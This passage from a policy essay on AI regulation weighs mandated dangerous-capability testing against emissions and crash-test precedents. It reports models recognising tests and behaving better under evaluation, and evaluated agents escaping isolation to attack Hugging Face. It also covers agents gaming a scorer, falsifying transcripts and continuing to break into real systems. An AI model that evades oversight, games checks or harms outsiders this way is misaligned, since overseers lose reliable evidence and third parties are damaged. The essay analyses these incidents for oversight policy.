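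An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a published test. Suppose there are 100 dangerous techniques, a model starts with a score of 60% on each, and a regulator tests only ten of them. The developer works on those ten until the model's score on them falls to 10%, well below the limit. The average across all 100 techniques has fallen only to 55%. The developer may sincerely believe that it has made the model safer, and the regulator's figures will support that belief.

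A cap on dangerous capability also reverses the usual incentive. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, and the main worry is that a model has seen the answers. Under a cap they would want low scores, so they would have little reason to look for the instructions or tools that bring out a model's full ability.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a test, but a language model may learn to recognise one without anybody intending it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They looked for it in the model's written reasoning, so they would have missed any recognition it did not write down. They also found evidence that models behaved better when they recognised a test.

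Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers measure a rate of about 0.8%, a modest underestimate. If it recognises 99% of them, they measure 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in use. A fall in the measured rate might therefore mean only that the model has become better at recognising tests. Test recognition might also explain GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's honeypots.

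In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into outsiders' systems. In both cases, the models' reasoning about the test was part of the cause.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. In its technical report, OpenAI says it turned certain safeguards off for the test so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

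Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stuck agents got around their isolation and began leaving messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

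Many of the agents already had a way to produce the flag without using the specified flaw, but they expected, from what they had read about ExploitGym, that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the extra check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

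METR's account of motive is less certain than its counts. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model mainly responsible and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The cases it saw were all minor, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. But an agency that judged compliance from these transcripts would need to keep them where the model being tested could not alter them.

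OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

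| Model | What happened | What the model did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was in a simulation |
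| An internal research model (one run) | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That is fair for the configuration, which people got wrong, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was real. Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. This is the opposite of the mistake that worries regulators most. Training models to expect simulations may lead them to treat real targets as harmless.

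These incidents show that testing can cause harm. A test of dangerous capability has a powerful model attempt a harmful task, often with its safeguards off, whereas testing a diesel engine in a laboratory endangers almost nobody outside it. In six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, the model broke into real systems. At that rate, the same would happen in about 130 of the 3 million runs needed to support a one-in-a-million limit. Better containment should reduce that number greatly, but an agency that mandated such tests would have to count the cost of containment as part of the cost of the rule.

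The test setting can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. The original setting would greatly overstate the risk for ordinary customers, but a regulator worried about thieves running a stolen model without those protections might want to use it. The law would have to specify which kind of use the test should resemble.

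### What would keep a test honest

Penalties for concealment have an advantage over liability for a catastrophe, because the government can punish a false test report before anyone is hurt and while the developer is still solvent. The diesel cases suggest that the penalty has to be large. The truck-engine makers paid $83.4 million, or about $64 for each of the 1.3 million engines. Volkswagen faced a $14.7 billion judgment in the United States, or roughly $30,000 for each car it had sold there.

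Such penalties work best where someone knows about the deception. In an earlier case, General Motors programmed Cadillacs to run on a richer fuel mixture when the heating or air conditioning was on, a condition the official test did not cover. EPA found records showing that the company's technicians knew how this affected emissions. If a model learns by itself to recognise tests, there may be no such records. A law could instead punish a developer for failing to report signs that a model recognises tests, but people do not always understand what they have seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27 that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

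Secret or frequently changed tests make it harder for a developer to prepare for particular questions. They would have caught the developer in the example above, who dealt with ten of 100 techniques. They help less if a model recognises tests in general, since new questions in a familiar artificial setting may still look like a test.

Unannounced tests also raise a legal difficulty, which California's regulator encountered with Toyota. Its rules required cars to detect leaks of fuel vapour, and Toyota's system did so in the standard laboratory test. But the system missed leaks when the regulator borrowed Toyotas from a few employees of the state's environmental protection agency, made small holes in the fuel-vapour systems and drove the cars. The regulator ordered a recall of about 337,700 vehicles. Toyota replied that the rules required the system to run only in conditions found in the standard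 test, and an administrative law judge recommended dismissing the order. California lost the case and rewrote its rules to cover ordinary driving. An AI agency using unannounced tests would similarly need a rule that described the range of conditions in advance, even if it kept the questions secret.

Independent testers were essential in the Volkswagen case, and they could work without the company's cooperation because anyone could obtain a Volkswagen and drive it with a measuring device on board. By contrast, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so outsiders could study its behaviour only with OpenAI's cooperation. METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation's questions, and OpenAI chose the period. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reported that every important redaction was mentioned. METR acknowledged that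 it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, a pressure that a legal right of access would remove.

Testers would also need access for long enough. METR thinks a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A tester who had to certify a model before a planned release would rarely get that much time.

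Measuring emissions on the road did the most to rescue the diesel rules. It exposed both deceptions and became EPA's main way of checking trucks in service. The other remedies depended on it, because without road measurements the independent researcher would have had nothing to report and the government would have had no reason to look for concealment.

AI developers can also monitor models in use. During the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that system includes improvements based on what it learned from the attack. OpenAI now requires such monitoring when its most capable models use tools in training or evaluation. Staff responding to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they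 cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would address the failure of June 27, when staff investigated the warning and let the run continue.

But monitoring of this kind could not check a limit on catastrophic AI risk as directly as portable devices checked diesel emissions. EPA could measure on the road the same pollutant it had limited in the laboratory, and the damage built up gradually. Regulators took almost seven years to catch Volkswagen. By then it was far too late for some people, but most of the pollution the cars would otherwise have caused could still be prevented. An AI regulator could monitor precursors to a catastrophe, but it could not check the estimated probability of mass casualties against a measurement from actual use.

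An agency without that later check would have to regulate the pre-release test more closely. Besides setting a pass mark, it would need to specify who runs the test, how closely the test conditions must match real use, which safeguards must be turned off, who keeps the records, and how the testers contain the model.

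## Whether a mandated testing procedure is a design standard

If an agency specified all of these details, a developer could object that it had still written a design standard, but for tests instead of models. The objection is stronger against some testing rules than others, because "mandatory testing" can mean at least four different things.

### Four rules that all require testing

Suppose an agency worries that a model might help a beginner make a pathogen. It could write any of these rules.

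| Rule | Example | Who chooses the test | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-mark rule | A model must not score above 20% on the government's biology test | The agency | The agency |
| Prescribed-test rule | Developers must run the government's biology test and report the score | The agency | Nobody |
| Open-method rule | Developers must test for dangerous biological skills, by methods they think suitable, and report what they find | The developer | Nobody |
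| Own-limits rule | Developers must choose their tests, write down the result at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back, and then do so | The developer | The developer |

A model that would score 60% on the government's test is treated differently under each rule. Under the pass-mark rule, its developer cannot release it. Under the prescribed-test rule, the developer can release it after reporting the 60% accurately. Under the open-method rule, the developer may never run that test, and might report a reassuring result from one that is easier to pass. Under the own-limits rule, a developer that had adopted the same test could release the model if its written limit was 70%, but not if it was 50%.

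For decades, US tyre makers have followed a rule that prescribes a treadwear test but sets no pass mark. They measure how fast the tread wears on a set road course, compare the result with a reference tyre's and publish a grade. They can lawfully sell a tyre with a poor treadwear grade.

### What a crash test fixes and what it leaves open

US car safety rules are a well-developed example of the pass-mark rule. Under a 1966 statute, NHTSA sets standards for how cars perform, and each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers asked the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review an earlier version of Standard 208, the standard in Patricia Wood's case. That version would eventually have required every new car to protect its occupants without their having to do anything.

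To check a car against that requirement, a tester puts dummies fitted with instruments in the seats and drives the car into a fixed barrier at 30 mph, both head-on and at an angle of 30 degrees. In another test, a moving barrier hits the side of the car at 20 mph. In a third, the car rolls over at 30 mph. The pass marks are mostly readings from the dummies:

- The chest must not decelerate at more than 60 g, apart from very brief peaks.
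- The load on the upper leg must not exceed 1,400 pounds.
- A head-injury index, calculated from the strength and duration of the deceleration, must not exceed 1,000.
- In the rollover, no part of a dummy may extend outside the car.

NHTSA specified the test speed, barrier and dummy, but not the design of the car. A manufacturer could use air bags, padding, a stronger body or a device not yet invented. An appeals court later called the 1972 rule a performance standard for this reason, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*.

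The carmakers disagreed, arguing that NHTSA had chosen the injury limits with the air bag in mind and that no other device could realistically meet them. The Sixth Circuit found nothing in the record to contradict this, but noted that manufacturers would remain free to develop other systems that complied. NHTSA had already proposed rules for one alternative, seat belts that worked as passive restraints. The carmakers' complaint shows that a test can have much the same effect as a design standard if only one design can pass it.

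A test can also exclude a whole type of product without naming it. Soft-top convertibles could not pass NHTSA's rollover test, and the court told the agency to reconsider because Congress had not meant safety standards to eliminate convertibles and sports cars. An AI agency could accidentally exclude every model with published weights if its test required developers to show that they could withdraw a model from every user within an hour.

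### Why the court rejected the dummy

The carmakers lost most of their arguments in *Chrysler* but won on the dummy. The court held that a standard is objective only if the compliance test meets three conditions:

1. The test gives identical results when the conditions are exactly the same.
2. A rational test procedure can decisively demonstrate compliance.
3. Compliance depends on readings from instruments and not on anyone's opinion.

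NHTSA had adopted a published industry specification for the dummy. It allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. It also allowed so much variation in the chest and head that two dummies that met it could give different readings for the same crash. Its drafters had meant it for research and had advised against using it as a rigid set of specifications.

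NHTSA offered to overlook a failure in its own test if the manufacturer had passed a proper test and the dummies accounted for the different results. The court called this assurance "illusory" because applying it would have required NHTSA to make up to three subjective judgements. The court struck down the paragraph specifying the dummy and told NHTSA to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a better specification.

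An AI agency would have the same practical problem, although no AI developer could rely on the word "objective" in the car safety statute. A developer needs to know before release whether the agency's test will agree with its own. Suppose the maximum permitted score is 20%, and a model can answer 18% of a large pool of questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions drawn at random from the pool, it would fail about one time in five. A model that could answer 22% would pass more than a quarter of the time. With 5,000 questions, either mistake would be rare. An agency could therefore make a score fairly repeatable by specifying a large enough sample.

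Scoring is harder to specify. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, came from different ways of counting the same attempts. An agency would have to decide in advance what counts as cheating and how to score it. If it left that decision to an investigator after each test, it would repeat NHTSA's mistake.

In *Chrysler* the court quoted, with apparent approval, NHTSA's reasoning that it could "freeze" the dummy's design with detailed drawings because the dummy is a test instrument and not something the agency regulates. A performance standard protects the manufacturer's freedom to design the car. By the same reasoning, an AI agency could fix every question, tool and scoring rule in an evaluation without writing a design standard for models.

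The division is less clear for AI because scaffolding can be part of both the test and the product, whereas a crash dummy is never part of the car. If the agency freezes the test scaffolding, developers and attackers may soon have something better, and the test will understate what the model can do. Better scaffolding alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% on the same kind of software flaw. If the agency instead tests each model with its developer's scaffolding, the test is more realistic, but two models with the same score may have been tested under different conditions.

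The court also did not decide whether the dummy predicted human injury well, because the dummy had already failed on repeatability. An AI benchmark could be repeatable and still be of little use to an agency in estimating the risk of a pathogen attack.

### The dissent's alternative

Judge William Miller, who dissented from the ruling on the test dummy, thought the majority had confused the standard with the method of checking it. In his view, the standard was the set of injury limits, and "objective" meant measurable. He considered a test objective enough even if a person had to look to see whether a dummy's arm left the car in a rollover. He also thought the government could require industry to help develop the test, since it could require industry to develop the air bag.

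Miller's approach is attractive for frontier AI because few tests stay useful for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation within five months. If an agency could not set a limit until it had a finished test, advances in models might make the test obsolete by the time the rule took effect. Under Miller's approach, the agency could first adopt a limit on, say, how much a model improves a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task, and then refine the measurement.

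But a developer that helps to write its own test has an interest in making it easy. And even Miller thought NHTSA had to give manufacturers the complete test specification a reasonable time before the standard took effect. So both opinions support a fixed, published procedure before anyone has to comply, but they differ on whether the agency must have it when it issues the rule.

### The argument, premise by premise

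The case for calling mandated testing a design standard rests on three premises:

1. A testing mandate commands an action.
2. The action is a means to safety, and not safety itself.
3. The agency judges compliance by whether the developer performed the action, and not by whether the model is safe.

If all three premises are true of a rule, the rule is a design standard, because a design standard can require an action as well as a technology.

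Whether a rule commands an action depends on its wording. NHTSA holds manufacturers responsible for selling cars that would pass its crash tests, but it does not need to order them to run the tests. A manufacturer that can be sure from computer simulations that its cars would pass has met the requirement. An AI agency could similarly prohibit releasing a model that would score above 20% when tested by a stated procedure, and let developers decide how to make sure their models comply. The agency would need a right of access to unreleased models, because it could not buy them the way NHTSA can buy cars from a dealer. The other three testing rules do command developers to test.

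Testing is a means to safety, but in a weaker sense than the measures most design standards require. A scrubber removes pollution by itself, while a test does not change the model and makes people safer only if someone acts on the result. Defenders of mandatory testing therefore say that its product is information.

They are right, but the objection then applies to how developers get the information instead. If the aim is to learn how dangerous a model is, prescribing one test prevents developers from learning it in a cheaper or better way. The National Academies committee's scheme leads to the same conclusion because it counts required measurements as means.

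Under Circular A-4, the cost of this lost flexibility matters more. To use invented figures, if the government's test costs $3 million to run and a developer could get equally good information for $1 million, the rule wastes $2 million per model. If the agency instead required a particular safeguard costing $100 million a year, when the developer had an equally effective one for $40 million, the rule would waste $60 million a year. A rule about measurement will usually constrain a much smaller part of a developer's spending than a rule about the model.

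A common test also lets an agency compare models from different developers. Changing only the format of a test can move a model's measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points, so results from developers' separate tests may not be comparable. The $1 million test in the example would therefore be a worse substitute than it appears.

The third premise separates the four rules most clearly. Under the prescribed-test and open-method rules, a developer complies by testing and reporting honestly, however alarming the result. Under the pass-mark rule, a developer that runs the test perfectly and scores 60% may not release the model. Even a score of 10% is only a proxy for safety, just as a chest deceleration below 60 g is only a proxy for survival, but the 1972 rule was still a performance standard. If using a proxy turned a rule into a design standard, most emission limits would be design standards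 too.

Every performance standard needs some test, so prescribing one does not by itself settle whether a rule is a design standard. This is a good defence of the pass-mark rule but not of the prescribed-test rule, whose test does not check compliance with any limit.

An agency that keeps the distinction in mind can classify each rule fairly easily:

- The pass-mark rule is a performance standard based on a proxy, unless only one design can pass.
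- The prescribed-test rule is literally a design standard, but for measurement and not for the model.
- The open-method rule tells developers to investigate without telling them how, so it is closest to a management-based standard.
- The own-limits rule is a management-based standard, because developers plan their own response to risk and must follow the plan.

An agency could also set a performance standard for the testing. It might secretly train 30 models to have a harmless skill and conceal it, then require a developer's testers to find the skill. If they found it in all 30, the 3/n bound would put their miss rate below 10%. The developer could use any method that worked. The main doubt is whether deliberately hidden skills are as hard to find as those a model picks up in ordinary training.

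### Testing's three places in Circular A-4

In its 2003 circular, OMB does not discuss whether a testing mandate is a design standard. But it mentions testing, or something that requires it, in three places, and an agency would have to justify a test differently under each.

In its guidance on performance standards, OMB tells agencies to count the cost of assuring compliance. The cost of a test attached to a pass mark is part of this, so the agency should compare it with what developers save by choosing their own safeguards. The agency does not have to defend the test as a departure from OMB's preference for performance standards.

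OMB also lists a "standardized testing and rating system" among the informational measures it often prefers over direct regulation, and notes that the system could be mandatory. The prescribed-test rule fits this description almost exactly, so an agency could present it as one of OMB's favoured alternatives even though it is a design standard for measurement.

OMB recommends informational measures where people lack the information to choose well. A driver who sees a tyre's grade can buy a safer tyre. An AI developer's customer is unlikely to be the victim of a pathogen attack that someone else carries out with the model's help, and so has little reason to pay more for a model that makes one less likely. A public ranking of models by how much they help with pathogens would also be useful to attackers. A reporting rule would probably do more good if developers sent the most sensitive results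 to an agency that could act on them, and its value would then depend on what the agency could do.

The remaining mention is in OMB's presumption against economic regulation. OMB is sceptical of controls on who may enter an occupation or a line of production, but makes an exception for those indispensable to protecting health and safety. Its example is the tests the FAA gives commercial pilots.

Requiring a model to pass an official examination before release looks a lot like requiring a pilot to pass a flight test. Both assess ability without requiring the examiner to understand how a brain or a model works. But pilots want to show that they are skilled, and an examiner can trust a good landing. A dangerous-capability test requires evidence that a model lacks a skill, which is much harder to get.

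The exception also requires more than a comparison of costs. An agency would have to explain why the examination was indispensable, for instance because no response after release could undo a pandemic. The presumption mainly concerns rules that restrict competition, so an agency might argue that it does not cover a safety rule at all. NHTSA's standards keep non-compliant cars off the market, yet few people would call them controls on entry. A rule is more like a control on entry if a developer must wait for an official's permission than if it certifies its own model and takes responsibility for the result.

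### Current and proposed duties

Lawmakers have mostly chosen rules that let developers decide how to test. The state and EU laws below are not subject to Circular A-4, but they could serve as models for a federal rule. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a detailed plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

| Duty | Status | Closest type of rule | Who chooses the test | Who sets the limit |
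|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted | Own-limits | Developer | Developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enacted | Open-method | Developer, within recognised protocols | No numerical limit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Own-limits | Mostly the developer | Developer |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | Own-limits, above a federal minimum | Developer, with the government also testing | Developer, above the minimum |
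| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Open-method, with court orders in extreme cases | Developer and outside evaluators | Congress, as a level of harm |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House | Government review before release | Government | Government, case by case |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state does not choose the tests or the thresholds. ARI counts three states with laws on safety frameworks and says these laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. On ARI's description, the laws in New York and Illinois also let developers set their own limits.

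These laws give developers almost all the flexibility that OMB could want, but they also let developers set their own limits, which OMB does not want. The second plant in the two-plant example saved $6 million by switching fuel, but it still had to halve its emissions. Under an own-limits rule, the plant would also decide how much to cut. An agency could not then count the whole $6 million as a saving, because part of it might come from cutting emissions less. Whether developers set demanding limits in practice depends on how well such management rules work.

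Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models, must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct adversarial testing and assess and mitigate the risks. The article names no test and sets no pass mark, so at present it is close to an open-method rule. If a standards body agreed on one protocol for biology and regulators accepted nothing else, it would become a prescribed-test rule without any change in the law. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, under which they define their own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk.

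ARI's blueprint addresses the main weakness of the own-limits rule. A developer would still write its own framework, but it would have to explain why its tests were sufficient and define its thresholds by model behaviour or evaluation results. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks. Government examiners would then check separately whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework itself.

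How much flexibility this leaves depends on the minimum standards. If the regulator required only a "well-justified" biology threshold, developers would keep nearly all their flexibility, and the regulator would have to judge their justifications. If it required every threshold to be no higher than 20% on a named test, the minimum would be a pass mark. ARI's plan could therefore start as a management-based standard and become a performance standard as the tests improved, which is a sensible order.

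The plan is less convincing where it says that new standards could never expose the public to lower safety margins than the previous set. That rule makes sense where someone can measure the margin, but nobody can measure it for a catastrophe. A regulator that had adopted a faulty test might therefore struggle to prove that replacing it would not reduce safety, and could be left enforcing a test with as many broken tasks as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

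### Federal bills and release reviews

The federal government's review of unreleased models is officially voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 requires agencies to develop a framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. ARI nonetheless claims that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers already face an entry control without knowing what they have to achieve, which would be worse for them than a published pass mark.

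Several proposals in Congress would go further. Both parties support bills that would make developers adopt a risk-based framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But on December 1 it was still unclear what shape legislation would take after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

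The bipartisan FRONTIER Act seems to belong to this group. It covers risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft it grew out of would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Such audits would leave developers their flexibility if auditors checked them against their own frameworks, but much less if auditors applied a fixed list of tests.

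Other proposals are less developed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the instruction to "be safe". In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). How much freedom that role would leave developers depends on whether the government would only test models or also set the limits.

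Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans, and registered outside evaluators would regularly review them. The Commerce Department could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model might foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

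The draft gives developers much flexibility, and its ultimate limit is defined by harm rather than a test score. But the judge would need a way to decide whether an evaluation result amounted to a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties. The summary gives no probability above which the risk would be too high. Without one, the two sides' experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had exceeded the limit.

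The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, comes closest to the pilot's test. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to examine capabilities relevant to serious cyberattacks and to chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally deploy the model only after implementing the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

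This is a control on entry, but whether it is also a design standard depends on what the NSA recommends. The NSA could tell a developer to reduce successful jailbreaks below a stated rate and leave the method to the developer, or it could require a particular filter, which would be a design standard. The Commerce Department would write regulations to implement the act, and OIRA would expect a Circular A-4 analysis if they were costly enough. But a recommendation about one model is not a general regulation, so OIRA would probably never review the instructions that restricted developers most.

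## Requiring a risk-management process instead

Many of the laws and bills just described would leave developers to work out what could go wrong with their models and what to do about it. Regulators in other industries have often done the same when they could neither measure the outcome nor specify how to achieve it. An agency that chose such a management-based standard for frontier AI would want to know whether it suits the industry and whether it has reduced risk elsewhere.

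### When regulators turn to management rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into three stages: planning, acting and producing outputs, which include harm to other people. Design standards regulate the acting stage, performance standards regulate the outputs, and management-based standards regulate the planning. The best choice among them depends largely on what the government can find out easily.

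A performance standard is workable if officials can cheaply measure the harm or something closely tied to it. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, officials can identify a good technique once and require everyone to use it. The case for a management-based standard is strongest when neither condition holds. Firms then know much more than the government about the dangers in their own operations, and the regulator tries to make them use that knowledge.

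Food safety is a good example. US meat inspectors traditionally relied on sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but plants sometimes have to ship perishable meat before the results arrive. Plants also differ greatly in their products and methods. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required meat and poultry plants to write hazard plans. A plant lists the hazards at each stage of production, finds the points where it can control them, and chooses its own limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then monitors those points, corrects any failures and keeps records.

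Frontier AI meets the first condition, since nobody can easily measure catastrophic risk. It is less clear that it meets the second, that firms differ widely from one another. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US frontier developers at five to ten. These companies are more alike than food processors such as pizza factories and slaughterhouses. But Coglianese and Lazer call an industry homogeneous only if its technology is also stable over time, and AI may change so quickly that a safeguard suited to every developer this year might not suit any of them next year.

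### The argument for applying them to AI

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that requiring a risk-management process is probably the only approach that can cope with general-purpose AI. It compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades. Developers build and train these models in many different ways, customers use them for purposes nobody foresaw, and each use brings its own dangers. A regulator could not know enough to dictate how to build the models.

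They think performance standards often fail for the same reason. A regulator can require an outcome only for a problem it has identified, and it needs a way to test for compliance. They expect this to make performance standards as infeasible as design standards in many cases, perhaps most.

They make an exception for narrow uses. A model that checks legal citations has a defined task, so a regulator could require a certain accuracy even if the underlying model can do many other things. *Leashes, not guardrails*, a companion paper by Coglianese and Crum, gives the example of AI-assisted brakes, which a regulator could test the same way as any other brakes. But the exception lasts only as long as the use stays narrow. A restaurant might install a model to take orders and then let it answer questions about allergies, where a mistake could kill someone.

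Their argument is more persuasive for AI in general than for catastrophic risk. Their examples of harm include biased hiring software, a fatal collision with a self-driving car and social media posts about suicide, and no regulator could write a separate standard for every such harm. An agency concerned only with mass casualties has far fewer threats to cover, such as pathogens, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. It could cap a model's score on a test of dangerous biology without foreseeing every other use of the model. The difficulty of checking compliance is a more serious problem for such an agency, because a test score is such weak evidence of the probability of a disaster.

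Coglianese and Crum would also allow some specific requirements alongside a management rule. For instance, a regulator could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

### What happened in other industries

Early results from management rules looked good in several US programmes, but Coglianese and Lazer, who collected the figures, warn that most are before-and-after comparisons that do not control for other causes.

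| Programme | Reported change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard plans for meat and poultry | Salmonella about 10% to 60% less common than before, depending on the product | USDA introduced limits on salmonella at the same time |
| Hazard plans for food generally | Combined rate of seven bacterial infections down 23% from 1996 to 2001 | Many other things affect how often people get food poisoning |
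| Safety plans for chemical plants | Damage claims down 40% from 1987 to 1997 | The first of the federal rules dates only from 1992 |
| Massachusetts plans to reduce toxic chemicals | Use down 41% and emissions down 87% from 1990 to 1999 | Several nearby states without similar programmes also beat the national average for emissions |

Later studies used better methods. Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) examined state laws that require manufacturers to plan how to prevent pollution. Plants covered by these laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted their programmes, and also found strong evidence that the programmes can affect toxic releases. For food, Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study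 by Minor and Parrett as evidence that illness fell after hazard plans became mandatory.

This is reasonable evidence that planning rules can work, but the pollution results depend on the plants' own reports. According to an earlier version of the second study, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Massachusetts firms also had unusually strong incentives to carry out their plans, because using fewer chemicals often saves money. The state requires them only to write a plan, yet about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had implemented at least some of their projects. An AI developer that delays a release because of a dangerous test result usually loses money, so it seems less likely to follow through voluntarily.

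Many firms that were required to write hazard plans wrote poor ones. Three years after the plans became mandatory for fish processors, most processors still had plans that broke the rules. USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of them, the hazard analysis, on which the rest of the plan depends, was incomplete. The 47 were less than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical.

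None of this shows whether management rules prevent rare catastrophes. In the summary of their 2018 report, the National Academies say the effectiveness of such rules is inherently difficult to assess because the events they are meant to prevent would be rare even without them. Coglianese's slides on the report describe a "paucity of systematic empirical evidence" about the advantages of any type of rule. Based on theory and case studies, the committee still thought management rules may be useful where the sources of risk are complex and vary from site to site, as is often the case with rare disasters.

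Researchers could evaluate the pollution laws because someone had counted the pounds of chemicals released, so the best evidence for management rules comes from places where a regulator could have measured the outcome and set a limit on it. An AI agency would have to extrapolate from that evidence to a harm that nobody can measure.

### Making firms look for bad news

A planning rule can also backfire. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to save $1 million, so it will do the exercise if it costs less than $100,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the exercise will reveal an improvement that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to make it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of the exercise to the firm falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not do it.

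An AI developer would face a similar choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough search for dangerous capabilities costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding one that requires a $200 million delay. If the law only required developers to follow plans they wrote themselves, searching would cost a developer $25 million on average, and not searching would cost nothing.

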